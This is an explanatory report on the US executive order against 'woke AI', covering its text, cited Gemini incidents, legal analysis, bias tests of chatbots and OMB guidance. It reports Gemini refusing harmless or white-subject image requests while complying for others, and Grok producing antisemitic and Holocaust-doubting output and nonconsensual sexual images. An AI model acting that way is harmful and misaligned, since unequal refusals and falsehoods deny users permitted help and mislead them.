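# Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government": its text, its requirements and how they have been applied

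## What does the order say, and why does it single out diversity, equity and inclusion?

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows US federal agencies to buy only those large language models (LLMs) whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. LLMs are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. "Woke" is a mostly hostile label for progressive views on race, sex and gender. The only ideology the principles name is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the common term for programs that aim to improve the representation and treatment of groups such as women and racial minorities.

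Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists two other AI orders from the same day, one to speed up construction of data infrastructure and one to promote exports of American AI.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, but it binds agencies only within the limits of existing law. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said in a statement about a later AI order, reported by Government Technology, "An executive order cannot create law". Executive orders also may not last. FIRE, a free speech group, noted of an earlier batch of Trump's orders that one person, the President, can change or reverse any of them.

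The order affects AI companies through procurement, the government's buying of goods and services under contract, and puts no direct duty on them. An agency describes what it needs, companies make offers, and the agency signs a contract with the one it picks. The contract's terms bind the company, and if the company breaks them, the agency can demand a fix and eventually end the contract. The two offices that matter here are the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House and directs how agencies carry out the President's policies, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies buy through.

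*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, fills less than three pages. Section 1 gives the purpose, section 2 the definitions, and section 3 the two principles. Section 4 gives OMB 120 days to write guidance and requires agencies to put compliance terms in their LLM contracts. Section 5 contains general provisions.

The order covers executive departments, military departments, independent establishments and wholly government-owned corporations. It does not cover Congress, the courts or the states. It applies to large language models (LLMs), meaning generative models that are trained on "vast, diverse datasets" and answer prompts in natural language. Agency heads use factors supplied by OMB to decide whether to extend the principles to LLMs that their own staff build and to other kinds of AI. OMB also makes exceptions "as appropriate"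 for national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military and similar purposes.

Section 5 makes the order subject to existing law and available funds. It also gives nobody an enforceable right, so a company that loses a sale or a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot can't sue under the order. Presidents put this clause in most executive orders, and it does not block suits based on the Constitution or a statute.

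### The case against DEI

Section 1 argues that Americans need reliable outputs from AI because they will use it to learn and to find information. It says accuracy can suffer when developers build "ideological biases or social agendas" into a model. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies because DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". It concludes that the government has an obligation not to buy models that put an agenda ahead of accuracy.

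A lot depends on what counts as DEI. The drafters list four things that it includes in AI:

- suppressing or distorting factual information about race or sex
- manipulating "racial or sexual representation" in what a model produces
- incorporating concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism"
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

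Suppressing facts is untruthful by definition, so that charge needs no evidence. Manipulating representation is untruthful when the user wants a picture of a real historical group, but it is much harder to call untruthful when the user wants a picture of a nurse. Discrimination is wrong, but it doesn't have to involve a falsehood. The list of concepts fits the argument worst, because a model can explain them accurately. Critical race theory is a school of legal scholarship that looks for racism in laws and institutions, and unconscious bias is a topic in psychology. An agency lawyer may need a model to explain either one. The order does not make clear whether "incorporation" means explaining such an idea, relying on it without saying so, or promoting it.

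In *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, says the order is not itself neutral because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. That is true of the order's examples, but its neutrality principle covers "ideological dogmas such as DEI", so an agency could also apply it to a right-wing position it judged to be dogma.

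The order's drafting history explains its focus on DEI better than its text does. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, and told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". Sacks went to Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist who had fought DEI programs at colleges and workplaces, for a definition of "woke", according to an Associated Press report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). By then the administration had spent six months dismantling DEI elsewhere in government, from federal contracting to the Foreign Service, and the order extended that campaign to AI.

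Rufo's own reasoning, given in City Journal, was that all AI companies choose values for their models, whether they publish them (as Anthropic does, in what it calls a constitution) or not, so the only question is which values. That's a fair point, but it's awkward for an order that demands neutrality, because if every model has values, a "neutral" model may just be one whose values the buyer accepts.

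Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025), in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a podcast from nine days after the signing, focused on the difference between section 1 and the rest of the order. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, suspected that two different people wrote the two parts, one to please a political audience and one to produce workable rules, and noted that section 2 defines neither DEI nor "woke". The two parts may be less separate than this suggests, because section 3 still uses the term DEI, and a contracting officer looking for its meaning will find only the list in section 1.

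### The three incidents

Section 1 cites three incidents as evidence without naming a company. Each matches news reports about Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024, seventeen months before the order.

The order's best-known example is in section 1, which says that a major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The Washington Post (2024) described viral screenshots in which a request for a portrait of a Founding Father had produced a Black man, an Asian man, a Native American man in a headdress and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. A request for "an image of a pope" had produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that week, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that there was no excuse, as MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'*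 (2024) reported.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

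Section 1 is therefore accurate about the outputs, but its account of the cause is less well supported. The drafters blame a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have added ethnic terms to users' prompts, or ranked images of darker-skinned people higher before displaying them. Both changes are made after training. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also blamed the rewriting of prompts. The difference matters to buyers because deleting an instruction, which a vendor can do in an afternoon, is easier than retraining a model.

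The venture capitalist and Trump adviser Marc Andreessen called the images "100% intentional", while Google called them an overcorrection for the tendency of image tools to favor lighter skin. These accounts overlap more than either side admits, since Google did push for diversity on purpose and denies only that it wanted the historical errors.

Nobody established how common the errors were. Before the shutdown, a Post reporter asked Gemini for images of an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, among others, and got white people. The Post also noted that some of the mocked images were more plausible than they looked. Several Black cardinals were contenders for the papacy, and archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, though neither fact defends the images of the Founding Fathers or a female pope.

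In the next incident, "another AI model" refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while complying for other races. This matches Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, in which Gemini replied that it was "hesitant" to celebrate white people because the media had long favored their achievements. It complied with the same request for Black, Native American and Asian people. Fox Business' follow-up, *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, tested the same request on four chatbots. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot failed on the white version, Meta AI managed it, and ChatGPT returned planets, books and a DNA helix, but no people. So "another AI model" could mean Copilot or, for a second time, Gemini.

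This is arguably better evidence for the order than the Founding Fathers example. Systems from more than one company treated identical requests unequally, and a wish to serve users around the world doesn't explain that. But the evidence comes from one news outlet that tried a handful of prompts, on systems whose answers vary from user to user. The White House fact sheet omits this incident but includes the other two.

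The last incident is the only one about text. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reported that a user asked Gemini whether it would be acceptable to misgender Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and that the answer began with "No". Musk called the answer alarming. But Thalen's *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner* showed that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own company xAI, gave nearly the same reply to at least one user. Musk promoted Grok as the anti-woke alternative, so its reply more likely came from training data or crude caution than from a developer's DEI agenda. Gemini's answer was also a silly response to a moral question and contained no false statement of fact, although the incident was supposed to illustrate a threat to truth.

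Two of the three incidents used to justify the order concern images, but its binding terms cover models that produce language. A stand-alone image generator doesn't meet the definition of an LLM, so the principles don't apply to it unless an agency head chooses to apply them. The distinction is less clear for a product like Gemini, in which a chatbot passes the request to an image model (Imagen 2, in this case). If the chatbot rewrites the prompt first, an LLM is influencing the image.

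Other evidence was available. Fabio Motoki, of the University of East Anglia, and co-authors found that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered political questionnaires much like an average Democrat. Motoki told Oremus, however, that OpenAI's tools lean Republican on some topics, such as US military supremacy. Scholars who spoke to NPR for *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, published by WBHM, saw no proof that any major developer had designed a chatbot to give liberal answers.

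The order also omits the most recent case of a developer steering a model with awful results. Earlier in 2025, xAI had instructed Grok to put "truth-seeking" ahead of political correctness, and Grok then produced antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "mecha-Hitler". *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* quotes letters in which Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, complained of a similar omission and cited Grok's statement that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. A chatbot's remarks about its training are poor evidence, but xAI's instruction to Grok is much stronger evidence against treating DEI as the only threat worth naming.

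### Buyer or regulator?

According to the end of Section 1, the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but may be selective about what it buys. A regulator sets rules for a whole market and punishes those who break them, while a seller who dislikes a buyer's specifications can decline to sell.

As written, the order covers only what the government buys. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Rozenshtein reads it as allowing a company to sell a "Woke GPT" to the public and a different model to the government. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only makes developers disclose one, which Chilson called "pretty light touch".

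Critics answer that the government is such a large customer that its purchases inevitably affect the wider market. EFF, the digital rights group, argued that features companies add to win government contracts often "roll down to the user". The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argued that a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change, for example, will probably get much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee assessing grant applications. Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, compared the order to China's control of chatbots, except that it uses contracts rather than censors. Chilson rejected the comparison, since nothing in the order dictates or forbids particular outputs.

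Rufo's account unexpectedly supports the critics on spillover, because he described it as the plan. He wrote in City Journal that the theory behind the order is that Washington has "enormous influence over technology companies via contracting", and that its requirements will shape the future of the industry. That is hard to reconcile with a government that merely wants the right tool for its own staff.

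Whether the spillover happens depends partly on engineering. Rozenshtein expects little spillover because developers have only loose control over what a model absorbs from a huge body of text, but can easily swap the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. They could therefore keep one version for agencies and another for everyone else. The wording of section 3 points the other way, because it has agencies buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles, and companies mostly develop a model once, for all customers. Fear of losing a contract can also lead a company to change its model even when no contract term requires it. The Brennan Center asked whether, if an answer that offended the administration went viral, officials would threaten the vendor's contracts until it changed the model.

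The constitutional argument is similar. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing speech because of its viewpoint, but the government may have a viewpoint of its own and pay for speech that suits it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the government could fund family-planning services on the condition that the funded projects gave no abortion counseling. Doctors in those projects could still give that advice outside the funded program.

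The limit appears in the Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had attached two conditions to its money for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. Groups could not use the money to promote prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. The Court struck down the second condition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013), the government has wide latitude over the message inside a federal program but may not control speech outside it.

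By the same reasoning, *Rust* supports an agency that sets requirements for the AI model its own staff use, because those requirements fall inside the program. The 2013 case weighs against an agency that requires the vendor's public model to behave the same way, or requires the company to renounce DEI as a belief. Rozenshtein thinks the order is permissible, and the written version of that analysis, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), concludes that it is "likely constitutional". In Rozenshtein's view, the disclosure of system prompts also looks legally safe, because courts let the government require factual and uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, and a buyer has reason to ask what it is buying.

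Most of the serious objections concern how officials might use the order. EFF accepts that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoint, but objects to its using that power to shape what the public gets. Jain thinks a First Amendment challenge depends on how agencies carry out the order. R Street, a free-market think tank, considers a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely but calls the precedent dangerous, since a later administration could interpret the same undefined terms differently. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) goes further and treats the demand for freedom from "ideological bias" as a violation in itself. It makes a good case about vagueness but does not address the cases on government purchasing, which are the main obstacle for anyone who wants to strike the order down.

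No court has ruled on Executive Order 14319, and as of early December 2026 no lawsuit against it has made the news. Rozenshtein predicted this in 2025, reasoning that an AI company hoping for an enormous government contract won't want to sue the customer. The closest litigation concerns an order of March 26, 2026, that forbids "racially discriminatory" DEI activities by federal contractors. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., sued over that order in June, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. In October a federal judge in Maryland declined to block it, finding that the groups challenging it had not shown a likely free speech violation, as Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reported. The March order governs what contractors do, not what their software produces, so the ruling is only a loose guide to how a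 judge would treat a contract for a chatbot.

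## What do the two principles ask of a language model, and can compliance be measured?

Any judge or contracting officer who applies the order will work mostly from section 3, where the two principles take up just four sentences.

### Truth-seeking

Under the text in the Federal Register, an LLM must "be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". That covers asking for the unemployment rate or a summary of a court ruling, but not asking for a birthday poem. The word "analysis" makes the scope less clear, because someone who asks whether a tariff was a good idea is partly asking for analysis.

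Models must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The drafters did not repeat the limit to factual prompts here, so on a literal reading even a short story set in 1776 has to get its history right. They also did not specify what these aims take priority over. Section 1 points to DEI, but a developer could equally think of politeness or a user's wish for agreement. "Scientific inquiry" is also looser than "scientific consensus", so someone who doubts mainstream climate science could argue that inquiry means considering dissenting views.

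Finally, a model must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Because the information must be reliable, this duty applies when two good studies disagree but not when two politicians do. The drafters did not specify who decides which sources are reliable.

The order says models "shall be truthful", but the sensible reading of the truth-seeking principle is that developers must make a serious effort, since no chatbot could meet a standard of error-free answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the research company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that perfect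 accuracy is impossible because LLMs produce probable answers and do not calculate them, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The order leaves some room for this reading. It tells agencies to buy models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which makes compliance depend partly on how the developer worked, and it requires OMB to account for technical limitations.

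### Ideological neutrality

The neutrality principle contains one rule for the model and another for the company behind it.

The rule for the model requires an LLM to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that does not "manipulate" its answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". This rule does not mention intent, though "manipulate" suggests a purpose. The rule for the developer does depend on intent, because it bars developers from acting to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs. If a model leans left only because the web pages it was trained on did, its developer has followed the developer's rule, but the model may still not be a neutral tool. The order does not settle whether an agency may buy such a model.

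OMB's director, Russell Vought, restated both principles in the December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He left out the words "such as DEI", so the version agencies received names no ideology. The order's original wording still stands, however, because a memo can't amend an executive order. Vought also accepted that each principle's importance varies by tool. For software that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

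The rule for developers has an exception for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may write a socialist critique of a budget, for example, if a user asks for one. The "readily accessible" part matters more commercially, because section 4 requires OMB to let vendors meet the duty "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A developer can therefore comply even if it deliberately builds a value judgment into its model, as long as it discloses that judgment.

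Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models toward a list of character traits, including respect for "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). This trait is public, though a hostile reader could call it a deliberate ideological judgment. In an article carried by Jewish World Review, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, welcomed compliance through disclosure and called the order's text "pretty reasonable". Arnold worried that enforcement might shift from requiring disclosure to applying ideological pressure.

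The disclosure exception applies only to the rule for developers, so a model can disclose its slant and still fail to be a nonpartisan tool. Gab, a right-wing social network, openly advertises its model Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles" (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*), but a model that fit that description would not be nonpartisan. Disclosure to the buyer also may not reach users, since a vendor can give its documents to a procurement office without the caseworker who uses the chatbot, or the citizen who gets its answers, ever seeing them.

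### Three prompts

**"Who won the 2020 presidential election?"** Both principles lead to the same answer, Joe Biden. States certified the results and courts rejected the challenges, so the reliable information isn't contradictory and a model has no reason to hedge. Presenting two sides would be untruthful and would also favor one party's claim. Trump, who signed the order, has long denied that Biden won. Nothing in the order's text would support an official who called the correct answer partisan, but no clause explicitly protects accurate answers from that charge.

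On other factual questions, the two principles can seem to conflict. A truthful answer to why Black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans will include slavery, segregation and discriminatory lending, along with the dispute over how much each explains today. But section 1 counts the "incorporation" of systemic racism as DEI, and the neutrality principle forbids manipulating answers in favor of DEI. Reporting evidence isn't manipulation, so on a fair reading truth-seeking should take priority, but a vendor worried about compliance might still cut the history.

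Facts alone can't settle a question such as "Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" Truth-seeking applies to the factual parts, such as whether executions deter murder, and requires the model to say where the research is weak. Neutrality bars the model from pushing its own verdict, but it could mean presenting both sides, declining to answer, or reflecting what most people think. In tests that Schaul ran for The Washington Post, the models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Google's Gemini presented both sides even when Schaul asked whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources, and it was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. It's hard to tell from the order whether neutrality calls for presenting both sides of a question like that.

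**"Write a speech in favor of race-conscious college admissions."** The user has prompted the judgment, so the neutrality principle's exception applies even though the speech defends a DEI policy. The request is harder to reconcile with the truth-seeking principle, because a one-sided speech is not objective. Under the most workable reading, the model may argue one side as long as it doesn't invent statistics.

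The order is least helpful if the model writes this speech well and then refuses to write the opposing one. Either response might look acceptable alone, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them, as Fox Business did with the image requests behind one of the three incidents the order describes.

### The Grok letters

On August 28, 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups applied the principles to a real product, asking OMB to bar xAI's Grok from federal work. Axios (2025) reported that most of the groups object to many of Trump's policies and were using the administration's own approach to AI to make their case.

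The letter, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, misnumbers the order as 14099 but quotes its principles correctly. It lists Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, doubts about the Holocaust death toll, climate denial, sexual images of people who had not consented, and the "MechaHitler" episode.

Not all of these outputs clearly breach the principles. Casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll is the clearest breach, because it is historically inaccurate, and a chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler is not a nonpartisan tool. The sexual images are vile, but they are neither factual nor ideological answers. The rule for developers is harder to apply because it requires intent. The groups' best evidence of intent would be xAI's instruction to put "truth-seeking" ahead of political correctness. xAI could reply that it published Grok's system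 prompt, which Anthropic used in its own tests that autumn. Publication might help xAI under the disclosure exception, but it would not be a defense to a charge of falsehood.

In September GSA made Grok available to every agency for $0.42 each, through March 2027. A second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), asked OMB to suspend the deal, publish any safety tests and state whether anyone had checked Grok against the order. It also quoted Senate testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. When Senator Jacky Rosen raised Grok's antisemitic answers, he replied that the examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". He told Senator Markey that a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate.

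Kratsios conceded that particular answers from Grok were bad, which is different from finding that xAI had developed the whole product contrary to the principles. Public Citizen went too far in calling this an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violated the order, as did a statement on Common Dreams claiming that Kratsios said several times that Grok itself violated it.

The timing also helped GSA. Section 4 requires compliance terms only in contracts signed after OMB's guidance, which was still months away. Section 3 has no start date, so the groups could argue that it already applied, but it also tells agencies to consider that guidance.

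Public Citizen said that OMB replied to neither letter, according to MEXC. The groups sent a third in early 2026, after Grok had generated thousands of nonconsensual sexual images, as The Biggish's *Nonprofits demand federal Grok ban after thousands of nonconsensual deepfakes generated* reported. The correspondence did not settle how many bad outputs, over what period, make a model noncompliant.

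### How to measure a lean

To learn how a model usually behaves, someone has to ask it many questions and score the answers, because scandals reveal little about that.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the anonymized answers, which produced 180,126 judgments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both groups saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Democrats' agreement makes the finding persuasive, since they had no partisan reason to complain. But the study measures perceived slant, and a true answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it. This is less of a problem for questions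 about values, as most of these were.

OpenAI tests its models for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged", and GPT-5 grades the answers on five kinds of bias, including personal opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

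OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 5.75% of the company's US conversations in a sampled week touched on politics, policy or social issues.

Anthropic's test most closely matches the problem of the two speeches. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making the same request from opposing sides. A Claude model then judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Readers might distrust a company that grades its competitors with its own product, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with the Claude model on 92% of pairs. In a similar exercise, agreement among human graders was 85%.

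The graders disagreed about Meta's Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test setup was also uneven. Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed and GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, but Gemini still scored highest.

The questions in the Washington Post's June 2026 analysis came from the Stanford and Dartmouth study. Sun Media counted about 29 of them. Schaul limited each answer to 30 words and marked by hand whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Each model answered every question five times to check consistency. The model names and most of the percentages below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and the Claude figures come from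 Sun Media.

| Developer | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic, November 2025 | Answers to the Post's questions, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 93% both sides |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok: left-only more often than right-only |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Claude Opus 4.8: 43% left-only, 47% both sides, never right-only |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 80% left-only |
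| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | no figure |
| DeepSeek | not included | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 70% left-only |

Gab's Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, which suggests that a political lean is hard to remove even when the developer wants to remove it.

Claude's two results are compatible because the tests measured different things in different versions of the model. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when someone asks a plain question. Anthropic objected that the Post's test doesn't resemble normal use and that Claude usually has more room for context. That's a reasonable complaint about a 30-word limit, but the limit can't fully explain Claude's result, because Gemini fitted both sides into the same space. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said the same about Gemini's few one-sided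 answers.

Grok 4's score of 96% also shows that a high score guarantees little. The test averages over ordinary requests, so it can miss rare but serious failures that make the news.

There is less public evidence on the models companies have released since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for three of its 5.5 models, but The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) could not find the number of prompt pairs or the grader behind that score. The site, which describes itself as "machine-run", tested 36 pairs of its own, and two of the Claude models passed on 34 to 36 of them. That sample is too small to confirm 99%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write a Republican version of an email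 to a neighbor in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), also updated in October, refers readers to the 2025 test and gives no newer scores.

### Is neutrality possible?

Many scholars think the political neutrality these tests are meant to measure doesn't exist. As Schaul summarizes the argument, a middle position is still a position, and it tends to help whichever side is already stronger. On this view, Gemini's tendency to present both sides is also political.

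The objection rules out perfect neutrality, but models can still differ in how slanted they are, and developers can measure and reduce that slant. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved very differently on the same questions. According to the Polarization Research Lab, Westwood and colleagues also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans.

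Hall complained in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, and Anthropic concedes that no agreed definition exists. EPIC (2026) reported that in August 2026 four digital rights groups urged GSA to drop the principles from its draft contract terms as "ill-defined".

The choice of measure can also bring the two principles into conflict. A grader that looks for equally strong evidence on both sides will mark a model down for accurately reporting lopsided evidence, as truth-seeking requires. Opinion questions can also miss slant that appears in other tasks. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified far-left content 19.2% of the time but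 far-right content only 2.0% of the time. For an agency that uses an LLM to sort press coverage, these errors matter more than the model's views on the electoral college.

None of these tests can establish whether a developer meant its model to lean politically. Westwood and colleagues told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were assessing how users see the models, "not assess[ing] the motivations of AI companies". A lean can come from the web text a model learned from, the workers who rate its answers, or its written instructions, and the output may look the same in each case. Changes over time can hint at intent. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, only Grok had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington. Proof would have to come from the developer's own records, such as its system prompts and its guidelines for raters.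 Those are largely the documents that section 4 invites vendors to disclose, so a company that publishes evidence of its intent may also qualify for the exception.

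## What did the White House budget office tell agencies to do?

The order left OMB to decide which documents agencies should request. Section 4(a) gave it 120 days to issue guidance, in consultation with the government's procurement policy chief, the head of GSA and the White House science adviser. Under the text in the Federal Register, OMB had to:

- account for technical limits on what vendors can do
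- let vendors meet the transparency duty through disclosure, and avoid demanding model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs) or other sensitive technical data where practicable
- avoid "over-prescription" and give vendors latitude in how they comply
- give agency heads factors for deciding whether to apply the principles to LLMs their own staff build and to AI other than LLMs
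- make appropriate exceptions for national security systems

Most of these conditions pushed OMB toward light rules. OMB also began by consulting the industry. Its notice *AI Transparency Listening Session* (2025), posted on September 26, gave LLM developers and companies that build on their models a week to request a place in a series of meetings. OMB wanted to know whether companies gave their models instructions about political topics, and whether they had altered products to comply with state or foreign rules, such as the European Union's AI Act. The guidance lets agencies ask vendors about both subjects.

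The guidance was due on November 20, 2025. Vought signed it, as memorandum M-26-04, three weeks late, on December 11. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared it to the way the government would handle high-risk contracts, and noted that the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm analysis, called the guidance "relatively limited" because it prohibits no particular model, but also called it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services.

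### What the memo covers

M-26-04 applies to every LLM that an agency procures, no matter how the agency plans to use or modify it. That includes an LLM inside another product, such as a case-management program with a built-in chatbot.

OMB exempted all national security systems, saying that other policies already govern them, but it encourages agencies to follow the memo for these systems where practicable. The Pentagon still has to apply the memo to much of its ordinary office software, because the legal definition of a national security system generally excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll.

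OMB also exempted models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source license, which lets anyone use and change the software. With a free download, there may be no vendor to question or payment to withhold. Agencies should still check such a model against the principles before using it, but OMB lets them choose how.

The last major exclusion is for AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as when a construction company's staff choose to draft their emails with ChatGPT. The use is no longer incidental if the contract requires the company to produce its reports with an LLM.

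For models that agencies build themselves, OMB expects documentation of how staff trained and evaluated the model, what controls it has and how the team handles user feedback. For image, voice and other generative tools, agencies should use the memo to shape their document requests "where practicable". Crowell & Moring found that flexibility notable, given the order's complaints about images of historical figures. Vought put both sets of instructions under the heading "Applicability Factors", but they mostly list paperwork and give agency heads little guidance on when an image generator should be subject to the principles.

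### The documents

An agency must obtain enough information to determine whether an LLM complies with the principles. At a minimum, every solicitation (the document in which an agency invites offers) must request:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests
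- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a channel for telling the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

Many developers already publish at least some of this material. A vendor could supply all of it without giving the agency any evidence about political slant, because an acceptable use policy sets rules for users, a tutorial explains how to use the product, and OMB did not require cards to include tests for political bias. OMB also left the system prompt out of the minimum, although the order lists it first among the documents that can disclose ideological judgments.

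An agency may ask a developer for more information if the agency's planned use calls for it. It can ask what the developer did in training to keep answers factual, and what instructions the system prompt gives for cases where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask which outputs the safety filters block, how the developer uses red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, and what training took place outside the United States and in which country.

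The agency can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, interprets this as covering both state and foreign regulations, and the questions OMB asked companies in September support that interpretation. A developer that adjusted its model to comply with a state law on algorithmic discrimination might therefore have to tell its federal customers.

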